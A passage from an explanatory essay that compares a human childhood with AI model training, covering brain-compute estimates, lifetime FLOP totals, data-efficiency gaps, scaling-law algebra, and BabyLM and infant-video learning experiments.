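Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith cites a similar limit of about 2 × 10^22 operations per second from Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation. Converting bits into FLOP assumes that a computer could match the brain's useful work with at most one FLOP per erased bit. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP per second than this limit.

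The limit is so high because, according to one estimate that Carlsmith cites, synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy thermodynamically required to handle a bit. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. This falls within his main range, but the agreement is weak evidence because a bit isn't a FLOP.

The communication method starts from AI Impacts' estimate that neurons send each other between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found that machines handled about 1.7 billion such signals per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they compute at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There's no strong reason to expect the same ratio, since engineering and evolution are subject to different constraints on wiring. Carlsmith discussed the method only briefly and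 did not vet these numbers.

Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He called the numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly reused this work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which estimates how many digital minds the world's computers could run, uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, converts the same figure to 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, then raises it to 10^24 (about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s) because the brain is so efficient. The higher figure is for a machine doing the hardest human tasks, so it isn't a new estimate of the brain's computation. *The Cognitive Kardashev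 Scale* (2026) measures a civilisation's computing power in brains, using 10^16 FLOP/s for each. It describes this figure as a convenient unit and notes that there is no canonical estimate for the brain, and that counting computation in dendrites would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. At an average of one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement with Carlsmith therefore comes from using the maximum firing rate rather than a typical one.

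Estimates of the compute needed to copy a brain in detail span a much wider range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes an older range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biology the copy has to include. None of these works contains a measurement that would show which part of Carlsmith's range is right.

### A child's brain

Carlsmith's figures describe an adult brain. A newborn already has most of the neurons it will ever have, but its brain is only about a third of adult size. Synapses then multiply quickly. Anatomists who counted them in preserved tissue found that their density in the visual cortex peaks at around eight months, then falls by about 40 per cent by late childhood. In the frontal cortex, density peaks later, at roughly one and a half times the adult level, and continues to fall through adolescence. Some counts of dendritic spines, the small bumps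 where many synapses form, put the childhood peak at two to three times the adult density.

If each synapse received spikes as often as in an adult, the number of spikes through synapses would rise in proportion to the number of synapses. A child would then do perhaps one and a half to three times as much computation per second as an adult at the peak, and less than an adult in the first months. But firing rates may not stay the same, and synapse density is only a rough guide to the total number of synapses in a growing brain.

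Energy use suggests that a young child's brain performs about twice as much computation as an adult's. At around age five, the brain uses roughly two thirds of the body's resting energy, compared with about a fifth in adults, though much of that difference is due to the child's small body. In absolute terms, brain scans indicate that a five-year-old's brain uses a little under twice as much glucose as an adult's, and the excess gradually disappears during adolescence.

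Some of the extra energy goes into growth and may not support any extra computation. But if a child's brain used twice as much energy as an adult's, and all of the difference went to signalling, it could produce almost five times as many spikes. In Lennie's energy budget for the adult cortex, spikes and the pumping needed to recover from them use about 26 per cent of the energy, and the extra energy would raise that to 126 per cent of the adult total. Even this extreme assumption, applied to every year of childhood, raises the total computation by less than a factor of ten. Doubling the rate for the first 18 of 32 years raises it by a factor of about 1.6.

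### What counts as training

The length of a childhood is partly a matter of choice. Cotra's 32 years is only about twice the 15 that Byrnes suggested, and many countries set legal adulthood in between, at 18.

Sleep takes up about 40 per cent of the time between birth and 32. Leaving it out would cut the total by about 40 per cent, but the brain stays active during sleep and seems to use the time to strengthen memories. In one set of recordings from rats, spikes in the dendrites were five times as frequent as spikes in the cell body even during deep sleep. A developer who trained a model again on old examples would count those operations as training, so it seems reasonable to count the brain's operations during sleep as well.

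A harder choice is whether to include all brain activity or only the operations that change synapses. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines disappear over two weeks, and about as many form. A synapse that receives one spike per second receives 1.2 million spikes in that time, so growing and removing synapses would account for a tiny part of the total. Learning also makes existing synapses stronger and weaker, perhaps very often. Simple rules for this take about 3 to 5 FLOP per update, so if a synapse updates at every spike, learning could take more computation than passing on the signal.

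This choice could therefore change the total by a large factor, but comparing a child with a neural network mostly settles it. When developers report training compute, they include the computation the network does to process each example. To learn from the example, the training algorithm then works backwards through the network and calculates how the error depends on each unit's activity and on each parameter. Each calculation takes about as much work as processing the example, so learning from an example, including processing it, takes about three times as much computation as processing alone. Using GPT-3's exact count of 175 billion parameters instead of a rounded one, we find that processing its training data took about 10^23 FLOP and learning from it took about 3 × 10^23.

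For a fair comparison, the total for a child should also include both processing and learning. Carlsmith's range already includes both, so tripling the result to allow for learning would count learning twice. A few of the experts he consulted thought that learning roughly doubles the brain's computation, which is close to the factor for neural networks.

The factor of three also makes little difference for a network of brain-like size. Cotra pointed out that a brain uses each synapse about as often as a language model uses each parameter when the model reads or writes at human speed. At one token per second, a network with the 3 × 10^14 parameters she expected would perform 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s while processing and about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s while learning. Over a billion seconds, that totals 6 × 10^23 FLOP for processing or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for learning.

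### Totals for different assumptions

The totals below count all brain activity, including during sleep, at a constant rate of computation. The last row uses the network that imitates a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | 15 years | 18 years | 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 10^14 | 4.7 × 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
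| 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^16 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^30 | 2.0 × 10^30 |

The total depends far more on the brain's computation rate than on the number of years counted. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range for that rate multiplies the total by 10,000, while counting 32 years instead of 15 roughly doubles it. Leaving out sleep lowers the total and allowing for a child's extra synapses raises it, each by a factor of about two.

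The uncertainty about the brain's rate of computation is large enough to change whether an existing model such as PaLM exceeds the benchmark. If the rate is 10^15 FLOP/s, training PaLM took as much computation as two and a half 32-year childhoods. At 10^13 FLOP/s it took as much as 250 childhoods, and at 10^17 FLOP/s it took a fortieth of one.

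## How much data a child learns from

Training PaLM took far more text than a childhood does, though it is hard to say whether it took more computation, because the brain's speed is uncertain. People hear and read a few hundred million words at most before adulthood, while companies train language models on trillions. If machines really need thousands of times as much data as children do, they may also need far more than 10^24 FLOP.

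### Counting the words

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of the most advanced models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That is true only near the top of his range, since the ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion and a million at 200 trillion. He also counts each word as one token. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so a stricter count would lower these ratios by about a quarter.

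Patel's figure of 2,000 words per waking hour fits the measurements fairly well, though it describes a talkative home. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, extrapolated from samples of the speech around children to a soft upper limit of a million words a month, which is almost exactly Patel's rate. Children in homes with little talk may hear only 100,000 a month. These rates give a range of 3 × 10^7 to 2 × 10^8 words by the age of 20. Someone who reads two or three books a week from childhood might reach 4 × 10^8.

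The table shows how many times more data a model gets than a person, counting each word as one token.

| Words by adulthood | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Frank's lower estimate) | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 200 million (Patel) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (Frank's upper estimate) | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude in training data. The gap has widened since then because developers have kept adding data. He warned that some of the apparent difference in learning ability could come from the tests, since researchers give language models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. But adults can pass most of the tests given to language models after seeing only a tiny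 fraction of the text the models were trained on.

### Computation per word

AlphaStar used far more data than a person but less computation. A language model can also train on far more data than a child without using more computation. If a childhood takes 10^24 FLOP and includes 2 × 10^8 words, the brain performs 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word. A language model with 10^11 parameters performs about six FLOP per parameter for each training token, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The brain therefore uses about 8,000 times as much computation per word as the model uses per token. With the same total computation, the model could train on about 8,000 tokens for each word in the childhood.

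Chinchilla comes very close to this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

An 18-year childhood at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla used almost the same amount of computation but was trained on 7,000 times as many words as a child learns from in that time.

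Five quadrillion FLOP is five seconds of whole-brain activity, most of which is presumably unrelated to language.

Still, the figure suggests that a brain resembles a very large network. At six FLOP per parameter, a network that performs 5 × 10^15 FLOP per token has about 8 × 10^14 parameters, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses. In these terms, a childhood looks like training an enormous network with a single pass over a very small text. Developers would not normally train a network on so little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about a million childhoods. Chinchilla needed far less compute because it had less than a thousandth as many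 parameters as a brain has synapses.

### What the senses add

Children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that this removes the data gap between children and language models. According to one version of his argument, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has already received about as much data through vision. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) raises the same objection when comparing a three-year-old with a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

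Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out another version of LeCun's calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two optic nerves with a million fibres each. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (2 × 10^6 fibres) × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

The largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, so the child had received about 50 times as much data. But ten bytes per second per fibre is probably too high. Neuroscientists mostly estimate that the optic nerves carry around 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give a four-year-old between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes. LeCun's lower figure of 10^14 is therefore slightly high, though even the bottom of this range is a lot of data.

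Branwen replies in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the raw rate is meaningless because most of what people see is predictable. Someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives over four gigabytes at 10 megabits per second, nearly all of it repetition. Image-processing networks can represent a picture with a few hundred to a thousand tokens. If a child takes in one new picture per waking second, at 250 tokens each, the total by age 18 is about 9.5 × 10^10 tokens. Patel also allows for tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when he includes the senses. Compared with a person who has taken in 10^11 tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion has seen only 100 times as many, and one trained on 100 trillion has seen 1,000 times as many. These gaps are much smaller than a factor of a million, so the size of the gap depends heavily on whether sensory data should count.

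LeCun thinks redundancy makes video more useful. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which works only if the parts are related. Random noise contains the most information per byte, but a network can't learn from it because its parts are unrelated. A hundred views of the same cup add few tokens after compression, but they could teach a child that objects have backs. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun concludes that AI systems need to learn from images, video and audio so they can predict how their actions would affect the world.

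His point about redundancy is a good reason not to rely on compressed token counts, but it doesn't show that vision makes people intelligent in general. Branwen notes that training networks on several kinds of data has not greatly changed how they improve with scale, and that training on robotics data has not made them better at other tasks. That evidence comes from existing networks, which may make poor use of visual data.

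### Blind and deaf people

People who lack a sense provide a more direct test. Patel argues, without giving a source, that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. Branwen more cautiously writes that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

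Research on blindness mostly supports Patel. Children who are blind from birth tend to start reaching and crawling late, and some take longer to learn to use "I" and "you" correctly, but those without other disabilities generally catch up. Blind adults do about as well as sighted adults on verbal intelligence tests and often better on tests of verbal memory. They also know a good deal about sight. Adults blind from birth understand the difference between *peek* and *stare* much as sighted people do, and they can only have learned it from language.

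An optic nerve has about a million fibres and an auditory nerve about 30,000, so a blind child loses a large share of the raw sensory data but seems to lose little general intelligence. This is a problem for an argument that measures a child's learning data in bytes. However, blind children can still hear, touch things and move around, so their success shows that people can do without vision, but not that they can do without sensory experience altogether.

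Patel adds that people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. Deaf people's average scores on nonverbal intelligence tests are close to hearing people's, but how much language they took in depends on how they grew up. Signers express ideas at about the same rate as speakers, so a deaf child with fluent signing parents may get plenty of language, although the child can't overhear a conversation without watching it. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born. Some of these children go for years with very little language.

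Going without language early in life has lasting effects. Deaf adults whose first language was a sign language they learned late, at school, have more trouble with its grammar than people who signed from birth, even after decades of use. They also do worse than people who learned to speak, then lost their hearing and started signing at the same age. Those people already had a first language, so starting to sign late can't be the whole explanation. Deaf children of hearing parents are often years late in understanding that somebody else can hold a false belief, while deaf children of signing parents usually understand it at the normal age.

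Psychologists studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or conventional sign language and communicated through gestures they had developed at home. They had jobs and used money, but when asked to match the number of objects in a set, they were reliable only up to about three and made approximate guesses above that. Decades of experience with normal vision had not taught them to count exactly.

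This evidence supports Patel on vision. It gives less support to the idea that a child could manage with almost no language, and it shows a problem with lifetime totals, whichever side uses them. A token count treats a million words at age two as equal to a million at 20, even though the earlier words seem to have an effect that the later ones cannot.

### Whether a larger model would need less data

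Larger networks learn more from each token, so perhaps machines need so much data only because they are smaller than brains. Patel guesses that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the 100 trillion synapses he assumes for the brain. He tests the idea with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

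L is the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to use about 1 per cent less data. The best balance is where the benefit of one change exactly cancels the cost of the other:

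αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The penalty for too few parameters is then β/α times the penalty for too little data, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the number of parameters becomes infinite, the first penalty disappears. The model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, at which the data penalty alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

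With the original constants, making the model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A person needs less data than the model by a factor of more than 25,000. Making the model 20 times larger, to match Patel's figure for the brain, would reduce its data by a factor of only about 4.5.

Correcting the constants makes little difference to the factor. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted another version with both exponents at about 0.353, which also gives 7.1. Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the algebra mostly supports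 this. If α is 0.34, the factor can't exceed e^(1/α), or about 19, whatever β is. A factor of 50,000 would require α to be below about 0.09.

But the formula describes only ordinary transformers trained in the usual way, mostly with a single pass over the data. It can't show how much a different learner could get from the same text, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should try to increase the exponents. The models used to fit the formula also had at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinitely large model is a very long extrapolation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice about balancing parameters and data holds up well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts loss less accurately the further models are beyond the range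 used to fit it. Patel can fairly conclude that making current models bigger won't be enough. His further claim that people are on a different scaling curve seems likely, but it doesn't rule out machines getting onto that curve too.

### Small datasets and plenty of computation

Developers have a practical reason to look for such a method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. Their dataset had 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood.

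The obvious approach, repeating the data and enlarging the model, works only up to a point. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit then fades. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes made their models worse, because the models memorised the training text instead of learning patterns that held elsewhere. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

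They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models were consistently better. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models gave better results than those projected for a single infinitely large model. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the projected limit of all the improvements combined.

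Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a small further improvement, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much data, by also training the model on text with random words hidden. Their results also weaken the calculation above. Larger models gained more from extra data in their experiments, but in the formula Patel used, extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. One therefore can't safely remove the penalty for parameters and leave the data penalty unchanged.

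Other researchers compete on Slowrun, a benchmark with 100 million tokens and essentially unlimited computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes it as an extreme case of the same problem. At least one entrant in 2026 claims to use data about 13 times as efficiently as the baseline. That is more than the formula predicts for infinite size, although the two baselines differ.

Gains of 5 or 13 times are small beside a gap of 50,000 times, but these experiments were far from matching the brain's conditions. The largest model in the work by Kim and colleagues had seven parameters per token of text, while a brain has at least 500,000 synapses per word. Training that model for eight passes took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/75,000 of the compute of a childhood. Branwen's guess that brains succeed by training huge networks on little data is therefore largely untested. Matching a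 child in both compute and data would take a run of about 10^24 FLOP on 200 million words, and the best settings for such a run might be very different from those that work at small scale.

### Learning one more skill

Patel gives other evidence that trained models learn new skills slowly, besides the number of experts AI companies pay to teach them. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations by human operators haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

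Patel's most striking example is driving, because he counts the learner's whole life and not only the lessons. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel claims that even including the previous 16 years of life, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so the companies would have needed roughly 100 million to a billion hours. He doesn't say where his estimate comes from, and a fleet of cars can record far more data than its developers need. The comparison is also a little unfair, since companies hold their cars to a higher standard of safety than a teenager who has just passed a driving test.

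Amodei replied to Patel that trained models learn quickly in context. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly points out that networks look about as efficient as people in many narrow comparisons, including learning a language from a book. In 2024, Google reported an example of this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. A Gemini model given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its context translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

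This is good evidence that pretraining can produce a fast learner, and it makes the comparison with evolution more plausible. But a context of a million tokens holds only about 750,000 words, or 23 days of a child's language at Patel's rate. A model also starts the next conversation without what it learned in that context unless someone supplies the same text again, whereas a teenager who learns to drive still knows how the following week. To make a skill permanent, developers usually have to train the model again, which is the slow kind of learning Patel complains about.

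## Experiments that give machines a child's experience

A child and a commercial language model differ in both what they learn from and how they learn, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Several research groups have tried to hold experience roughly constant. They give a machine about as many words as a child hears, video from a baby's point of view, or the view from inside a newborn chick's cage, and then test what it has learned. Another group instead removed the cues that let adults use what they already know.

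### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train a language model on about as many words as a child encounters. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. At Frank's soft upper limit of a million words a month, a child hears 10 million words before turning one and 100 million by about age eight. At the low end of his range, 10 million words take about eight years and 100 million would take 83, so the competition gives machines more language than many children get.

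The organisers provide a corpus of 100 million words, but teams can use other text instead. About 29 million of the words come from conversations with young children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained on a mix in which only a third of the text came from the official corpus, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and stories (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). A larger language model wrote Cosmopedia after training on far more text than any child reads, so Cosmopedia's word count understates the amount of data used to produce it.

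The rules originally allowed unlimited repetition. Since 2025, a model can process at most a billion words in total in the Strict track, which usually means ten passes through the corpus, and 100 million in Strict-Small. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that hundreds of passes are unlike anything in childhood and favour teams with more computers. Bazin and colleagues think that even ten passes give the machine an advantage, since a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had argued earlier that people can keep learning by revisiting their memories, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

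The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Individual people choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Other tests check whether a model can track which objects are in which box, whether it has learned simple facts about the world, and whether the words it gives low probability are the ones people read slowly.

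### What the models learned from so few words

GPT-BERT scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 models trained on 100 million words did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. A network can therefore learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests from a child-sized amount of text, without being given any rules of grammar.

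Bazin and colleagues are more interested in constructions that children rarely hear. In his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech around a child fits many possible grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. A standard example is turning "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short questions could just as well have learned to move the first one, and would then ask "is the dog that barking is hungry?"

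Models do badly on these cases. GPT-2 networks trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a set of sentence pairs designed to test them, where guessing would score 50. They barely beat chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words.

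They conclude that language models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument, as some psycholinguists and philosophers claim, nor confirmed it. That seems right, because a model that learned the rule from a child's data would show that a learner can learn it without innate grammar, but a model that fails may just be a poor learner. These results are also weaker than they look because they come from GPT-2, which scores only 75 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, well behind GPT-BERT.

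The models' inability to learn from instructions is stronger evidence against any claim that they match a child. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test general language understanding by asking the models questions directly, but models trained on so little text could not do in-context learning reliably. The organisers therefore had to train each model further on every task. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for in-context learning appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times the data in the Strict track. An eight-year-old who has heard 100 million words can learn the rules of a new card game from an explanation. Pretraining may give a model a comparable ability, but with current methods it takes much more text than a child gets.

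### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025 the organisers used GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit on repetition, as the baseline. No team beat its best version in the Strict track. The winner on language tasks, a diffusion model that learns by filling in hidden words, averaged 58.4 against the baseline's 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3, slightly above the best baseline's 57.3. Its training method selected which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict.

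The 2026 workshop is at the end of October, so the official results aren't out yet. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published a snapshot of the public Strict-Small leaderboard from 8 September. Their own model was first with 42.25, and the best model from another team had 41.80. They say an automated research system developed their model, including the literature search and the experiments. The score is an average of nine measures on different scales, so it can't be read as a percentage of what a person knows or compared with the 2025 averages.

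The separate measures are more informative. The leading models scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP, below the 81 per cent that GPT-BERT reached in 2024 with the same number of words. The 2024 rules did not limit repetition, which may explain part of the difference. The models learned almost nothing from their 10 million words about everyday physical matters, such as how people use common objects. On a test of this knowledge, they scored between 36 and 41, when random guessing would get 37.5.

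It's harder to say how a child would compare. A baby in a talkative home may have heard 10 million words by ten months. She couldn't pass any of these tests, but she already knows that a cup falls when she drops it. A machine trained on the same number of words is better than she is at grammar but worse at almost everything else.

### Whether it helps to teach a machine like a child

Parents speak to babies in short, simple sentences, and the language children hear becomes more complex as they grow. Many BabyLM teams have tried to imitate this with curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard material. They have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply phrases are nested. Curriculum learning was the most common approach again in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues report that the most successful entries changed the network's design or what it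 had to predict.

Bazin and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from putting material in an order chosen by people. Letting the model's own predictions determine the order had a substantial effect, but there is little reason to think children's lessons are organised this way. A 2024 competitor was more favourable in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, writing that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. That is compatible with the later results if the useful inspiration concerns something other than lesson order.

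The kind of text doesn't seem to matter much either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which introduced a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages, cites similar findings for English, French and German. But in another study, GPT-2 did better when trained on a child-like mixture of text than on Wikipedia.

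Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and children learn by different computations, because a faithful model of a child should respond to child-like input. The inference is weak, because no child has learned language from Wikipedia alone and so nobody knows whether a child would learn grammar worse from it. Bazin and colleagues also acknowledge that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, and those children still learn to talk.

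Children have teachers and can see what people are talking about, so the organisers tried giving models both. One track in 2025 let a model practise with a larger model that corrected or scored its writing. Another combined text with captioned pictures. Choshen and colleagues report that no model with a teacher outperformed the entries in the Strict track, and that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baseline. The organisers may be partly responsible for the poor results with pictures, because competitors had to use image data that a separate network had already processed. Only one team entered the picture track in 2025. For 2026, the organisers merged both options into the main tracks.

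### Whether the best entries used more computation

In 2024, models that used more computation tended to score higher. After the organisers limited repetition, this correlation disappeared in both main tracks and remained only among the models that had teachers. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that a better method can beat more computation.

The evidence for this is thin. Only seven models entered the Strict track and 15 entered Strict-Small. Teams also reported their own totals, and some are impossibly small for a model that has processed millions of words. The limit on repetition also removed one of the easiest ways to use more computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules restrict words and passes but not FLOP. Teams can therefore still use larger networks, though none has come close to using as much computation as a brain.

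### Video from a baby's head

Text leaves out what a child sees. SAYCam, a video dataset that developmental psychologists released a few years ago, supplies some of it. Three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week from the age of six months to about two and a half years, producing more than 400 hours of recordings.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of this video, all from one child between 6 and 25 months old, for a 2024 study of word learning. The footage covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours. They extracted 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly spoken to him by his parents. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise.

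To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, only one of which showed a ball. Across 22 words, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 67 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, performance fell to about chance. The model had therefore learned the words from their timing, without any built-in assumption that words name whole objects or that each object has only one name. Psychologists have often proposed such assumptions to explain how children learn words.

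The result is impressive for so little data, but the test was easy in important ways. The model recognised objects from this child's own home much better than objects in unfamiliar photographs, where it scored only 35 per cent. It also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from a stream of sound. The test covered only visible things.

A less obvious problem with using the study as evidence against innate priors is that the child chose where to point the camera. He turned towards faces, picked up toys and held them close, and his parents talked about what he was looking at. Any innate preferences, such as the one newborns show for faces, therefore helped produce the training data, and a machine that learns from the video benefits from them even if it has no innate priors of its own.

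Researchers have since collected more varied recordings. The first release of BabyView, in 2024, had 493 hours of higher-resolution video from children between six months and five years old, at home and at preschool. The team trained networks on the images and the speech. Performance improved with more data, but the networks did worse than ones trained on curated data, especially in vision. Video from a camera on a child's head is blurred, repetitive and badly framed, and children evidently learn more from what they see and hear than these networks did from the recordings.

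A 2025 analysis by Alvin Tan and colleagues of video from infants' point of view helps explain why learning words from such material is difficult. They used CLIP to measure how often speech matches what the child can see. Matches, such as a parent saying "look at the ball" while a ball is in view, were fairly rare compared with matches in the captioned pictures that developers use. Larger networks and more hours of video won't necessarily solve this, since most of the speech around a child is about something out of sight.

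Vision alone may be more promising. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), a Stanford study, trained a network to predict how scenes in infants' video change. The network could then estimate depth and motion and tell where one object ended and another began, without separate training for each task. This suggests that part of the earlier weakness came from the training method rather than the video. These abilities are weak evidence of more general intelligence, though, because animals with much smaller brains have them too.

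### Chicks in a controlled world

Researchers can record only a sample of what a baby sees, but they can control everything a newborn chick sees. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared chicks from an earlier experiment with vision transformers, which apply the design of modern language models to images.

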